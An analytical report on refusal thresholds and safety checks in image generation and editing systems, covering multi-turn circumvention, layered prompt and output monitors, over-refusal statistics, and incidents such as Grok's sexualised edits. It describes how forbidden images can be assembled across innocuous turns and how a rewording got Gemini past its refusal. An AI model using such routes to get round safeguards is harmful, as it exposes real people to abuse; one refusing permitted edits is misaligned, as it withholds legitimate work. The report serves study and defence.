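# Refusal thresholds and resistance to multi-turn circumvention in image generation and editing models

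## How an image editing session works and where it can be refused

Image generation systems turn a written description into a picture, and most can now also edit an existing image when a user describes the change in words. Developers forbid some kinds of picture. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the launch post for the image tool in the GPT-4o chat model, gives child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes as examples. The system estimates the risk of each request and refuses when the estimate passes a set level, called the refusal threshold. A lower threshold stops more forbidden pictures but also refuses more ordinary requests. Choosing a threshold is harder when people work in many small steps, because someone can reach a forbidden picture through steps that each look acceptable, which is called multi-turn circumvention.

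In this report, a turn is one request and the response to it. A session is a series of turns in which later requests build on earlier prompts and images. A refusal is any outcome in which a safety decision leaves the user without an image, whether a model declines in words or a separate check blocks the request.

### From text to picture, and from picture to picture

Most image models use one of two methods. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided each time by a numerical encoding of the prompt, until a picture that fits the prompt remains. OpenAI's older DALL·E models worked this way. An autoregressive model builds the image one token (a coded fragment of the picture) at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the company's earlier GPT Image models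 needed 272 tokens for a low-quality square image and 4,160 for a high-quality one.

Instruction-guided editing adds the source image as an input. The model has to identify the part of the picture the instruction refers to, change that part and reproduce everything else. Many editors redraw the whole frame, with no guarantee that the other regions will stay the same. *Agent Banana* (2026), a paper on an editing tool of that name, shows Google's editor Nano Banana Pro distorting the details of a sofa cushion that the instruction had not mentioned. Users can also supply a mask, a shape that marks the area to replace. OpenAI's models use the mask only as guidance and may not follow its exact outline.

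When a model generates an image from text alone, the prompt gives a safety check most of the evidence about the output. In an edit, the output also depends on the image being edited, so the same prompt can produce very different pictures. For example, "add a signature at the bottom" is a trivial request for a watercolour but a worrying one for a contract. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes a model that takes images as inputs and transforms them, and lists this ability among the capabilities that pose new risks.

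### What the system carries from turn to turn

OpenAI offers developers two ways to use its image models. The first takes single calls, each with a prompt and optionally some images. The second supports conversations, in which the developer passes along an identifier for the previous response or image so that the next instruction builds on it. In these conversations, a chat model handles the user's instruction before the image model does. By default it decides whether the instruction calls for a new picture or a change to one already in the conversation, and it rewrites the user's prompt before sending it to the image model. A check might therefore examine the user's own words, the rewritten prompt, or both.

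Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-R2*, a paper on training models for this kind of work, write down the state of a session exactly. At turn *t* it is the sequence

(Y₀, T₀, Y₁, T₁, …, Yₜ, Tₜ)

where Y₀ is the starting image, each later Y is an image that the system generated, and each T is an instruction. They keep the whole sequence because an instruction can depend on something several turns back. A user may ask early on for every added object to be purple, or may write "change its colour" about an object from the turn before.

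A model can hold a session's history without making full use of it. Ye and colleagues found that in BAGEL, the open model they built on, attention to earlier prompts weakened markedly as a session went on, partly because each generated image takes up far more room in the model's input than a line of text. An application can also imitate a session with single calls by sending the latest picture back each time. The application then holds the history, and the company that runs the image model receives only one picture and one instruction per call.

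### Four turns of a picture book

A request can be stopped at five points: the chat model, the prompt check, the input-image check, the image model and the output check. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a safety document OpenAI published in April 2026, describes the three checks. Text classifiers can block a request before generation begins, image classifiers can block an uploaded picture, and a final step examines the finished image before the user gets it. In the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, OpenAI describes a single safety model that reasons about both text and images and monitors the image tool's inputs and outputs. A request can also be refused before it reaches the image tool, which in a chat product usually means the chat model declines it with a polite sentence.

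An image model that produces only pixels cannot decline a request in words. Developers can still train it to respond to a risky request with an acceptable picture, which is a safe completion rather than a refusal.

Suppose a writer is illustrating a children's book.

In the first turn, she asks for a watercolour of a hedgehog in a red raincoat crossing a stream. She has uploaded nothing, so the input-image check does not apply, but the other four points do. The most likely mistake is that the output check at the end misclassifies a smear of red paint as blood.

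For the second turn, she uploads a photograph of her daughter holding a paper lantern and asks the model to put the lantern in the hedgehog's paw. This request can now be refused at any of the five points. She only wants the lantern, but the photograph shows a real child, and OpenAI applied tighter restrictions at the 2025 launch whenever images of real people were in context. If the photograph stays in the conversation, those restrictions could apply to her requests for the rest of the book.

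All five points apply again to her third instruction, "make its light warmer and leave the rest alone". A prompt check that reads only this sentence has almost nothing to judge, because "its" refers to an object from the previous turn. The system made the input image itself, and that image has already passed an output check. It now goes through an input check too, because the monitor in Images 2.5 covers every image the tool receives.

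Fourth, she asks for the same hedgehog asleep in a burrow with the lantern hanging overhead. The chat model has to choose between editing the existing page and drawing a new one from references, and the writer may never learn which it chose. The system could again refuse at any of the five points. Across the four innocent pictures, it could have refused at fifteen points in total, and at every turn the image model could also have drawn something tamer than she asked for.

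A refusal therefore comes from the system, meaning the deployed product with all its checks and rules, and only sometimes from the model inside it. People outside the company often cannot tell which. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the API rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted. The developer had asked for six images, received none, and could not say whether the model was drawing bad pictures or the moderation was stricter. This is one person's anecdote, but the confusion is understandable. OpenAI now tells developers whether a request was blocked at the input or the output stage and gives a coarse category, such as violence or harassment. It withholds the classifier's scores, so developers cannot see how close a blocked request was to the threshold.

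### Two kinds of error

Every check makes mistakes in both directions. The table uses invented numbers for 200 requests, of which the policy forbids 10.

| | Policy forbids it (10 requests) | Policy allows it (190 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 9 correct blocks | 19 false alarms |
| Check passes it | 1 miss | 171 correct passes |

Recall is the share of violating cases that the check catches, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags, here 19 of 190, or 10%. Of the 28 flags, 19 are wrong because acceptable requests so outnumber violating ones that 10% of the first group is more than 90% of the second. Lowering the threshold far enough would catch the tenth violation, but it would also flag more acceptable requests.

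Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy allows. It overlaps with the false-positive rate but describes what happens to the user, whichever part of the system caused the refusal. If one check wrongly flags 19 of 190 acceptable requests, over-refusal is 10%. Adding a second check that also wrongly flags 19 leaves over-refusal at 10% if both flag the same requests, but doubles it to 20% if they flag entirely different ones, even though each check's false-positive rate is still 10%. Adding checks can therefore raise both recall and over-refusal, by amounts that depend on how much the checks' mistakes overlap.

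OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its API generate more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web, though nobody has audited that figure. At that scale, wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable images would block about 30 million a week.

### What fine control means, and how researchers test it

An example from OpenAI, in which each step builds on the one before, gives a fair idea of current practice. The first instruction is to combine two men and a dog from uploaded pictures into one photograph at a children's party. The second is to add unruly children in the background. The third is to redraw one man as retro anime and the dog as a plush toy, leaving the other man and the scenery unchanged. The fourth is to dress everyone in a sweater copied from another upload, and the last is to remove both men and move the dog to a new setting.

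Three abilities make this possible. First, the model has to make local edits, which users can now direct with a mask or, in Images 2.5, by placing a comment on the picture. Second, it has to keep characters recognisable from one image to the next. A customer quoted in OpenAI's launch post for Images 2.5 praises edits that keep the character and composition of the original, but OpenAI warns in its developer guide that recurring characters may still drift. Third, the model has to preserve detail it was not asked to change. OpenAI's older models let developers adjust how closely an edit kept to its source, whereas GPT Image 2 always processes input images at high fidelity.

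Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called EdiVal-Bench, built from 572 real images. Each image comes with three instructions to carry out in order, drawn from nine types such as adding an object, changing a colour or replacing text. An object detector checks edits that concern presence, position or number, and a model that reads images checks the others from close-up crops. A second score compares the unedited objects and the background with the original photograph. The automatic verdict on whether an edit followed its instruction agreed with human raters 81.3% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 85.5% of the time, which left little room to improve the automatic verdict.

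In a version of the paper that covers 16 editors, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 followed instructions best. It carried out the first instruction in 76% of cases, the first two in 56% and all three in 42%. An editor with an independent 76% chance of success at each turn would complete all three in 44% of cases, so compounding accounts for most of the fall. Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model from Alibaba, fell further than compounding would predict. It began at 73%, which would give 39% after three turns, but it managed only 23%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on real photographs and performs poorly on its own output, so small flaws build up. Editors have improved faster at preserving the original image than at following instructions. After three turns, GPT-Image-1 scored 75.5 out of 100 for consistency with the original, and its successor GPT-Image-1.5 scored 88.5.

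The newest editor in those results dates from March 2026, before ChatGPT Images 2.0, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6, so current products may well do better. Ye and colleagues also object that each instruction in EdiVal-Bench makes sense given only the latest picture, so an editor with no memory can score well. Their own benchmark, MICE-Bench, has 720 three-turn sessions in which the editor must remember an earlier rule or resolve a word like "its", but like EdiVal-Bench, it does not score refusals.

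The results still bear on refusals because they indicate what honest sessions look like. If even a strong editor often fails somewhere in three steps, ordinary users will rephrase requests, undo changes and try again. Their sessions will be long and full of fragments that mean little alone. A long or disjointed session is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and the session of someone who wants a forbidden picture can look much the same. A user with only a single prompt has to describe the whole picture in it, and that description can be checked. With an editor that remembers earlier turns, keeps characters consistent and preserves every detail, the user can instead supply the picture in parts, some in words and some in uploads. The evidence of what the user wants is then spread over several turns, with perhaps too little in any one of them to cross a refusal threshold.

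## What developers forbid and who can adjust the line

A developer has to define which images count as violations before it can set a refusal threshold. Companies publish usage policies that tell customers in broad terms what they may not do, and write more detailed rules for the people who train and test the checks. OpenAI calls its detailed rules model policies and has published parts of them. Both kinds of document sort violations into categories, such as sexual content, violence and hate, with separate exceptions for each. The rules apply to an image however the user arrived at it, whether in one turn or ten.

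A rule against abuse can depend on facts that a picture does not show, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit, or whether the user is teaching history or recruiting extremists. Because a check can examine only words and images, developers often enforce rules about consent or purpose by looking for something visible, such as nudity. Many disputes over refusals arise because what the check looks for does not always match what the rule forbids.

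### OpenAI's change of March 2025

OpenAI designed its DALL·E models to block all images of public figures. When it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it dropped that ban and loosened several others. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

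The new rules, set out in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o system card, let users depict adult public figures, subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful content that applied to edits of anyone's photograph. This allowed images for satire and history lessons. Public figures who objected could opt out. Jang explained that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection.

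An opt-out helps people who know that the model can draw them from their name alone, but it does little for a private person whose photograph a stranger uploads. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) forbade users to edit images of any real individual without explicit consent. Read literally, that rule covers drawing a moustache on a friend's holiday photo. It is also hard to enforce, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed.

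OpenAI also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the image did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. It generally allowed violence in art and fiction, but still tried to stop photorealistic gore in some contexts. Jang said that, without clear guidelines, the model had refused edits to make a person look heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. She argued that these refusals implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive.

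OpenAI became more cautious about artists' styles, adding a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI still allowed the styles of whole studios, which let users flood the internet with pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli. Even so, ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, apparently against OpenAI's intentions.

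OpenAI still aimed to block erotic imagery, sexual deepfakes, extremist recruitment material, encouragement of self-harm and visual instructions for making weapons. It was strictest about children. Users could generate a photorealistic image of a child from a text description, within the other rules, but they could not edit an uploaded photograph of a child at all. In March 2025, the model would have refused the picture-book writer's second request.

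To enforce the rule on children's photographs, OpenAI used a classifier to tell whether an upload showed a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. The company tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases and whenever a picture contained both a child and an adult. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but about 270 of the images it labelled as children, or 20%, were not photorealistic children. It also failed to label 22% of the photorealistic adults as adults. Since it almost never missed a photorealistic person, it must have labelled roughly one adult in five as a child. To limit how many children's photographs got through, OpenAI accepted that many adults would be unable to edit their own.

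Errors were more common where the line depended on context. OpenAI tested the whole system on conversations from outside red-teamers it had engaged to try to defeat the safeguards. In the erotic category, violating images got through in about 2% of cases, and the system refused about 12% of the requests that the policy allowed. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, the figures were about 5% and 20%. A check can usually recognise nudity from the picture, but it has much less evidence for telling a documentary scene from a glorifying one, or a joke between friends from bullying. OpenAI acknowledged that some harassment may be recognisable only to the target.

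### The current categories

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit non-consensual intimate content, harassment, fraud and political campaigning, among other things. Their rule on likeness is narrower than the July 2025 guidance. It forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which would cover a believable fake photograph but not an obvious cartoon. OpenAI may still apply the older guidance. The policies ban child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made any part of it, and any other sexualisation of people under 18. They also ban circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, so multi-turn circumvention is itself a breach.

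OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) groups violations into the categories the company uses to test its checks. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images in each category. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product.

| Category | Acceptable image | Blocked | Violating image got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
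| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The system blocked most of the sexual prompts and answered most of the others with an acceptable picture. Some of those pictures were presumably safe completions, but others may only reflect prompts that failed to produce what their writers wanted. OpenAI does not separate the two. The residual category, "Other", includes religious satire and compromising depictions of real people, so it covers much of what people complain about in photo editing.

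Small differences in the last column mean little. OpenAI warns that the number of prompts varies by category and that its automatic labels may contain errors. The extremism percentages could come from as few as 39 prompts, and a test that small could easily find no failures even if the true failure rate were several per cent.

### Who can move the line

Developers who build on OpenAI's image models can adjust the checks with the `moderation` setting. OpenAI's *Create image* reference page lists two values, "auto", the default, and "low", for less restrictive filtering. In effect, "low" raises the refusal threshold, but OpenAI does not say there which categories it affects or by how much. Developers can compare the two settings on ordinary requests, but testing the limits with forbidden requests is risky because the usage policies prohibit unsolicited safety testing.

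The setting changes how readily the filter blocks an image, but not the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), which introduced the setting, says that all inputs and outputs remain subject to the company's usage policies. No setting is stricter than the default, so a children's book publisher that wants less violence than OpenAI permits has to add its own check.

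Other companies have offered finer controls. In 2025, Google's Gemini API let developers set separate blocking levels for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, while protections for children stayed on at every level. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, used a single tolerance scale from 0 (strictest) to 6. Both companies may have changed these controls since. Separate levels for each category are better in principle, because a medical illustrator and a games studio need looser limits in different categories.

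OpenAI can also adjust its limits for particular users and partners. It applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and it may grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some policies. Users who think OpenAI has wrongly enforced a policy against them can appeal.

Sexual content involving children stays forbidden whatever the setting. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that it reports every instance, including uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, and bans the accounts involved. A user flagged by mistake can therefore be reported and banned as well as refused an image. To detect known material, OpenAI compares uploads with a database of confirmed images and reports the matches, which is much less error-prone than judging a new image.

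### The legal minimum

The law sets some of these lines, so companies cannot move them. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the NGO AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), describes the ban as covering both systems designed for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. The ban also extends to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The safeguard requirement matters most to large developers because it covers general-purpose editors that nobody designed for undressing people. Every check misses some cases, so regulators and courts will have to decide what miss rate is reasonable.

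An earlier EU directive, 2024/1385, requires member states to criminalise producing or altering material that appears to show someone in explicit sexual activity and then making it public. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making, or asking someone to make, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. This difference matters to companies that run image editors, because a user can commit the British offence by sending a request, while an American user may commit no crime under the Take It Down Act until the picture is online.

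The UK's Online Safety Act places separate duties on platforms. Mann (2026) explained in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that platforms must assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content, and reassess it before any significant change to the service. They must also take steps to keep the worst material from users and remove illegal content quickly once they know of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom does not rule on individual posts, so the platform has to decide whether a given image is illegal and must still choose a threshold.

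### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of other people. According to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*, a short instruction was enough to put someone in a bikini or lingerie, and one user found that this also worked on pictures of children. Grok's developer, xAI, admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix.

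AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures are another AI model's estimates of clothing, gender and age, and do not measure how many of the people were real or had agreed. Vergnolle (2026), citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images amounted to child sexual abuse material.

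These edits were abusive because they sexualised real people without their consent. A picture of an adult in a bikini breaks few rules on nudity, so a check that looked only for exposed bodies would have passed many of them. According to *AI отказва да сваля рокля, но маха хиджаб*, a Bulgarian news report from Dnes.bg, xAI later announced technical limits meant to stop Grok from undressing real people or putting them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. This changed the test from what the picture shows to what the edit does to a real person.

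Governments reacted within days. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal, French ministers complained to prosecutors, and the Indian government demanded an explanation, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain its conduct and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

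Enforcement has been slower. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, the regulator had by then disclosed new restrictions on Grok and begun deciding whether X had broken the law. The same report cites Reuters tests in which Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users stated in their prompts that the people shown had not consented. Vergnolle treats the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether Europe needs more rules or only to enforce the ones it has.

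### Open models on Hugging Face

Grok's safeguards failed, but a company was responsible for them. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, small applications that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Each Space's author chooses the model and decides whether to add any safeguards.

Bouchaud and Semenzin examined these tools in July 2026. They first had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of those that checked the output used the filter for sexually explicit pictures supplied with Stable Diffusion, an older open image model. The audit covered code that the Spaces' developers had written, so it could have missed a safeguard trained into a model.

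The researchers therefore also tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked directly for the person to be undressed. Seven complied. With only one picture and one request per model, the test is weak evidence of the exact compliance rate, but it does show that those seven models could be misused without circumvention.

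Finally, they published their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use. For a week they logged what visitors asked for and returned only an error message. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A second AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. The model labelled 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so a public-figure opt-out would have protected very few people.

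Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not present their Spaces as tools for sexual content. The figure could also be too high. Because the Spaces always failed, people may have reworded their requests and tried again, and removing duplicates would not have caught those attempts. People with ordinary photographs to retouch can also use polished commercial editors, so people who want other kinds of edits are overrepresented on free tools without checks. The figure describes demand at an unguarded tool and should not be used as an estimate for image editing in general, but it gives developers rare evidence of what people request when they expect no refusal.

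Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's high commissioner for children had referred the report's findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July, noting that the company already prohibited non-consensual sexual content and asking what it had done to enforce the rule (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a gap in safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

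A week later, on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a partial answer: a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face could test each Space before or after publication even if it is right that scanning every request is difficult. Such a test would not stop someone from downloading a model and running it at home, where they control every setting, but it would remove the easiest way to make such images.

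### Head coverings and the line at nudity

On 1 October 2026, *The Guardian* published a test of how chatbots respond to requests to remove a hijab. It followed a post by Julien Odoul, a far-right French politician, of a photograph of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her headscarf and long sleeves. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman on request, but both refused to remove her dress.

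Gemini at first refused to remove a head covering without the subject's consent, but it removed the covering when the newspaper described the change in terms of the woman's general appearance. Claude could not edit images, but answered that it would have declined. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all complied in a similar test by Arab News, so the same system can respond differently to similar requests. Dnes.bg reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's veil.

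When asked about the difference, Grok described removing the hijab as a fairly ordinary change of clothing or hair, and ChatGPT replied that removing the dress could expose the woman's body. These explanations are weak evidence because a chatbot writes them after the decision, and they may not match the check that determined it. The results are more informative, since both systems refused the edit that would have exposed the body and allowed the one that exposed hair, although a woman who wears a hijab for religious reasons may experience either as a violation. Eviane Leidig, a researcher at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told the newspaper that removing a veil may not clearly break platform rules but is still harmful.

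Under OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, such an edit to a real woman's photograph would have required her explicit consent, as would any other edit. *The Guardian*'s test did not break that rule, because the woman did not exist. But a check can fail to distinguish a photorealistic AI picture from a real photograph, and nothing in the reported results suggests that ChatGPT would have asked about consent.

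Enforcing the consent rule in full would require systems to refuse or question every change of clothes on a realistic person, even when a shopper is trying on a coat in her own photograph. A narrower rule could treat removing a religious covering like removing other clothing. Gemini's first answer suggests that a system can apply such a rule, and its second shows how easily the rule fails if the system checks only the instruction and does not compare the finished picture with the original.

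### Stricter or looser

Jang makes the main case for looser restrictions. She argues that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that people should not have to justify every small pleasure, such as a meme, against a hypothetical worst case. Broad restrictions feel safe to the people who write them because they never see what others would have created without them. The Decoder pointed to two other reasons for OpenAI to loosen its rules: competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no limits on images, and political pressure in the United States against content moderation.

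Her argument is most convincing for symbols, satire and fictional violence, where acceptable uses are common and a ban would block them all. It is much weaker for sexualised edits of real people, because the person harmed is usually not the user. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase, appeal or try another tool, but the woman in the photograph may not learn of the edit until it has spread. If the refusal threshold should fall as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm, it should be far lower for such edits than for a swastika in a history lesson.

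Jang also defends starting with permissive rules and revising them as evidence comes in. That works when mistakes are small and reversible. On Grok, users made large numbers of sexualised images within days, and later restrictions did not help the people already depicted. OpenAI did the opposite with photographs of children, forbidding edits at launch and promising to consider later whether it could allow them safely. Starting with restrictions is better when an edit could badly hurt someone who is not in the conversation.

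Stricter rules at the large companies may send some users to tools with no checks. The requests that AI Forensics logged on Hugging Face are consistent with this, but the researchers did not record where visitors had been before, so it is unknown how many had first been refused elsewhere.

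## The checks a request passes through

The system has to apply the developer's rules to every request within seconds. OpenAI runs several checks in a row because each one uses different evidence. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how many violating images two of these checks caught in a test.

### Before the image model starts

The prompt check in Images 2.0 used classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as violent and not violent. By the time it released Images 2.5 in September 2026, OpenAI was using large language models at this stage to check requests against its policies. A language model should be better at applying exceptions, such as the one for hateful symbols in a history lesson, though the card for Images 2.5 does not compare the two methods.

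Stopping a request before the image is generated saves computation, but a prompt check has to predict the image from the words. Image models often draw something milder than the prompt suggests, and they sometimes add things that the user didn't request. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, 78% of the images that the standard mode made from deliberately provocative prompts were acceptable. A prompt check that recognised all of those prompts would have refused them all. Whether those refusals would be mistakes depends on whether the policy forbids the request itself or only the requested image. OpenAI treats a request for sexual content involving children as a violation in itself, whereas a tame image may be an acceptable response to a request for a gory battle scene.

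In ChatGPT, the chat model can also decline a request before passing it to the image tool. OpenAI measured the effect of this extra layer in 2025 by rerunning thousands of its red-teamers' conversations against the safeguards for GPT-4o's image tool. With only prompt blocking and output blocking, the system produced violating images in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of requests that the policy allowed. When the chat model could also refuse, violating images fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, to 14.4%. The allowed requests in these adversarial conversations were probably closer to violating the policy than most requests from ordinary users.

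### A monitor on both sides of the image model

Requests that pass the first stage go to the monitor that checks the image tool's inputs and outputs. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model because the company trained it to reason about its content policies.

OpenAI has a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner, though its image cards do not say whether the monitor is the same model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the tool by giving it policy-labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgments and teaching it to explain them. OpenAI can update the tool's policy in production faster than it could retrain an ordinary classifier. When it launches a new model, OpenAI often begins with stricter policies and uses more computation to apply them.

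Reasoning takes more time and computing power, and image generation has little of either to spare. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the launch post for the November update, reports a total of 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second. OpenAI's faster model can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. A monitor that took three seconds to reason about each result would increase that wait by half.

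The input-image check can detect that an upload shows a child or contains nudity, but it must run before the edit exists. It can also miss a violation that depends on the instruction, such as adding a signature to a contract. In Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of input images and prompts to look for malicious edits of this kind. The monitor in Images 2.0 already checked all text and images going into the tool, but the card for that version does not mention analyzing them together.

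OpenAI also began describing the monitor as trained to reason about the content policies and the intent behind a prompt. Intent is harder to judge than content because the request may not reveal it. A lawyer preparing a sample contract and a forger could upload similar documents and type the same words.

The output check provides the strongest evidence about the picture because it examines what the user would receive. It can catch violations that the prompt did not reveal, including ones that the image model introduced by accident. It also has to read any text in the picture. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images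 and had the monitor apply it to every input and output.

To test the monitor on this policy, OpenAI assembled 772 images that fell into the risk category. It reported that recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) were comparable to those of its text-based biological safeguards, but the card gives no figures for either. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse.

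Images 2.6 lets users make GIFs, and OpenAI warned that a violation can come from the movement or order of the frames even if each frame is acceptable on its own. A monitor that judges each frame of a finished GIF separately can miss such a violation, however many frames it checks. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain difficult to detect.

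### How much two layers caught

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce violating images across all its safety categories. It ran them in instant mode, which generates the picture directly, and in thinking mode, which first reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect more, for a total of 6,944 images.

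An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture counted as violating. It then measured how many of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. The percentages in the middle five rows are shares of those violating pictures.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of all) | 464 (6.7% of all) |
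| Caught by output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode looks worse if one compares only recall. The two checks together missed 12.5% of its violating images, about three times the miss rate in instant mode. But users would have received violating images at almost the same rate in both modes, because the final rate depends on two quantities:

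share of images that are violating and shown = share that are violating × share of those that the checks miss

This gives 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%, in instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%, in thinking mode. With so few misses in each mode, the difference could easily be chance. Outsiders therefore need a company to publish how many violations its image model lets through to the checks, as well as the recall of those checks.

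The prompt check probably contributes less than its recall suggests. In instant mode it caught 529 violating images, but the output check would have caught 469 of those. Removing the prompt check would raise the number of misses from 27 to 87, while removing the output check would raise it to 156. The gap is wider in thinking mode, with 107 misses if only the output check remained and 242 if only the prompt check did. Both checks are worth having, but the output check prevents more misses, as one would expect because it evaluates the image itself.

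OpenAI emphasises that the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so 0.87% is not an estimate of the share of violating images among the billions that ChatGPT's users make. OpenAI does not mention uploaded pictures or follow-up instructions in its description of the test, so the results give no recall for the input-image check and no evidence about multi-turn circumvention. If the grader tends to overlook the same violations as the monitor, those images are missing from the count of 685, and the true recall is lower than 96.1%.

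The table also does not show how often the checks would have blocked acceptable images, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI achieved its recall with a sensible refusal threshold or a very low one. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the results in instant mode were a "safe output", meaning that the image was acceptable or that the checks caught it, but a system that refused every request would score 100% on this measure.

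In its September test, OpenAI reported a 1.64% rate of violating images shown by Images 2.0, nearly twice the April figure for instant mode, and did not explain the difference. It may have used different prompts, a stricter grader or a later version of the checks. Figures from two of these tests are safe to compare only when OpenAI ran the systems side by side.

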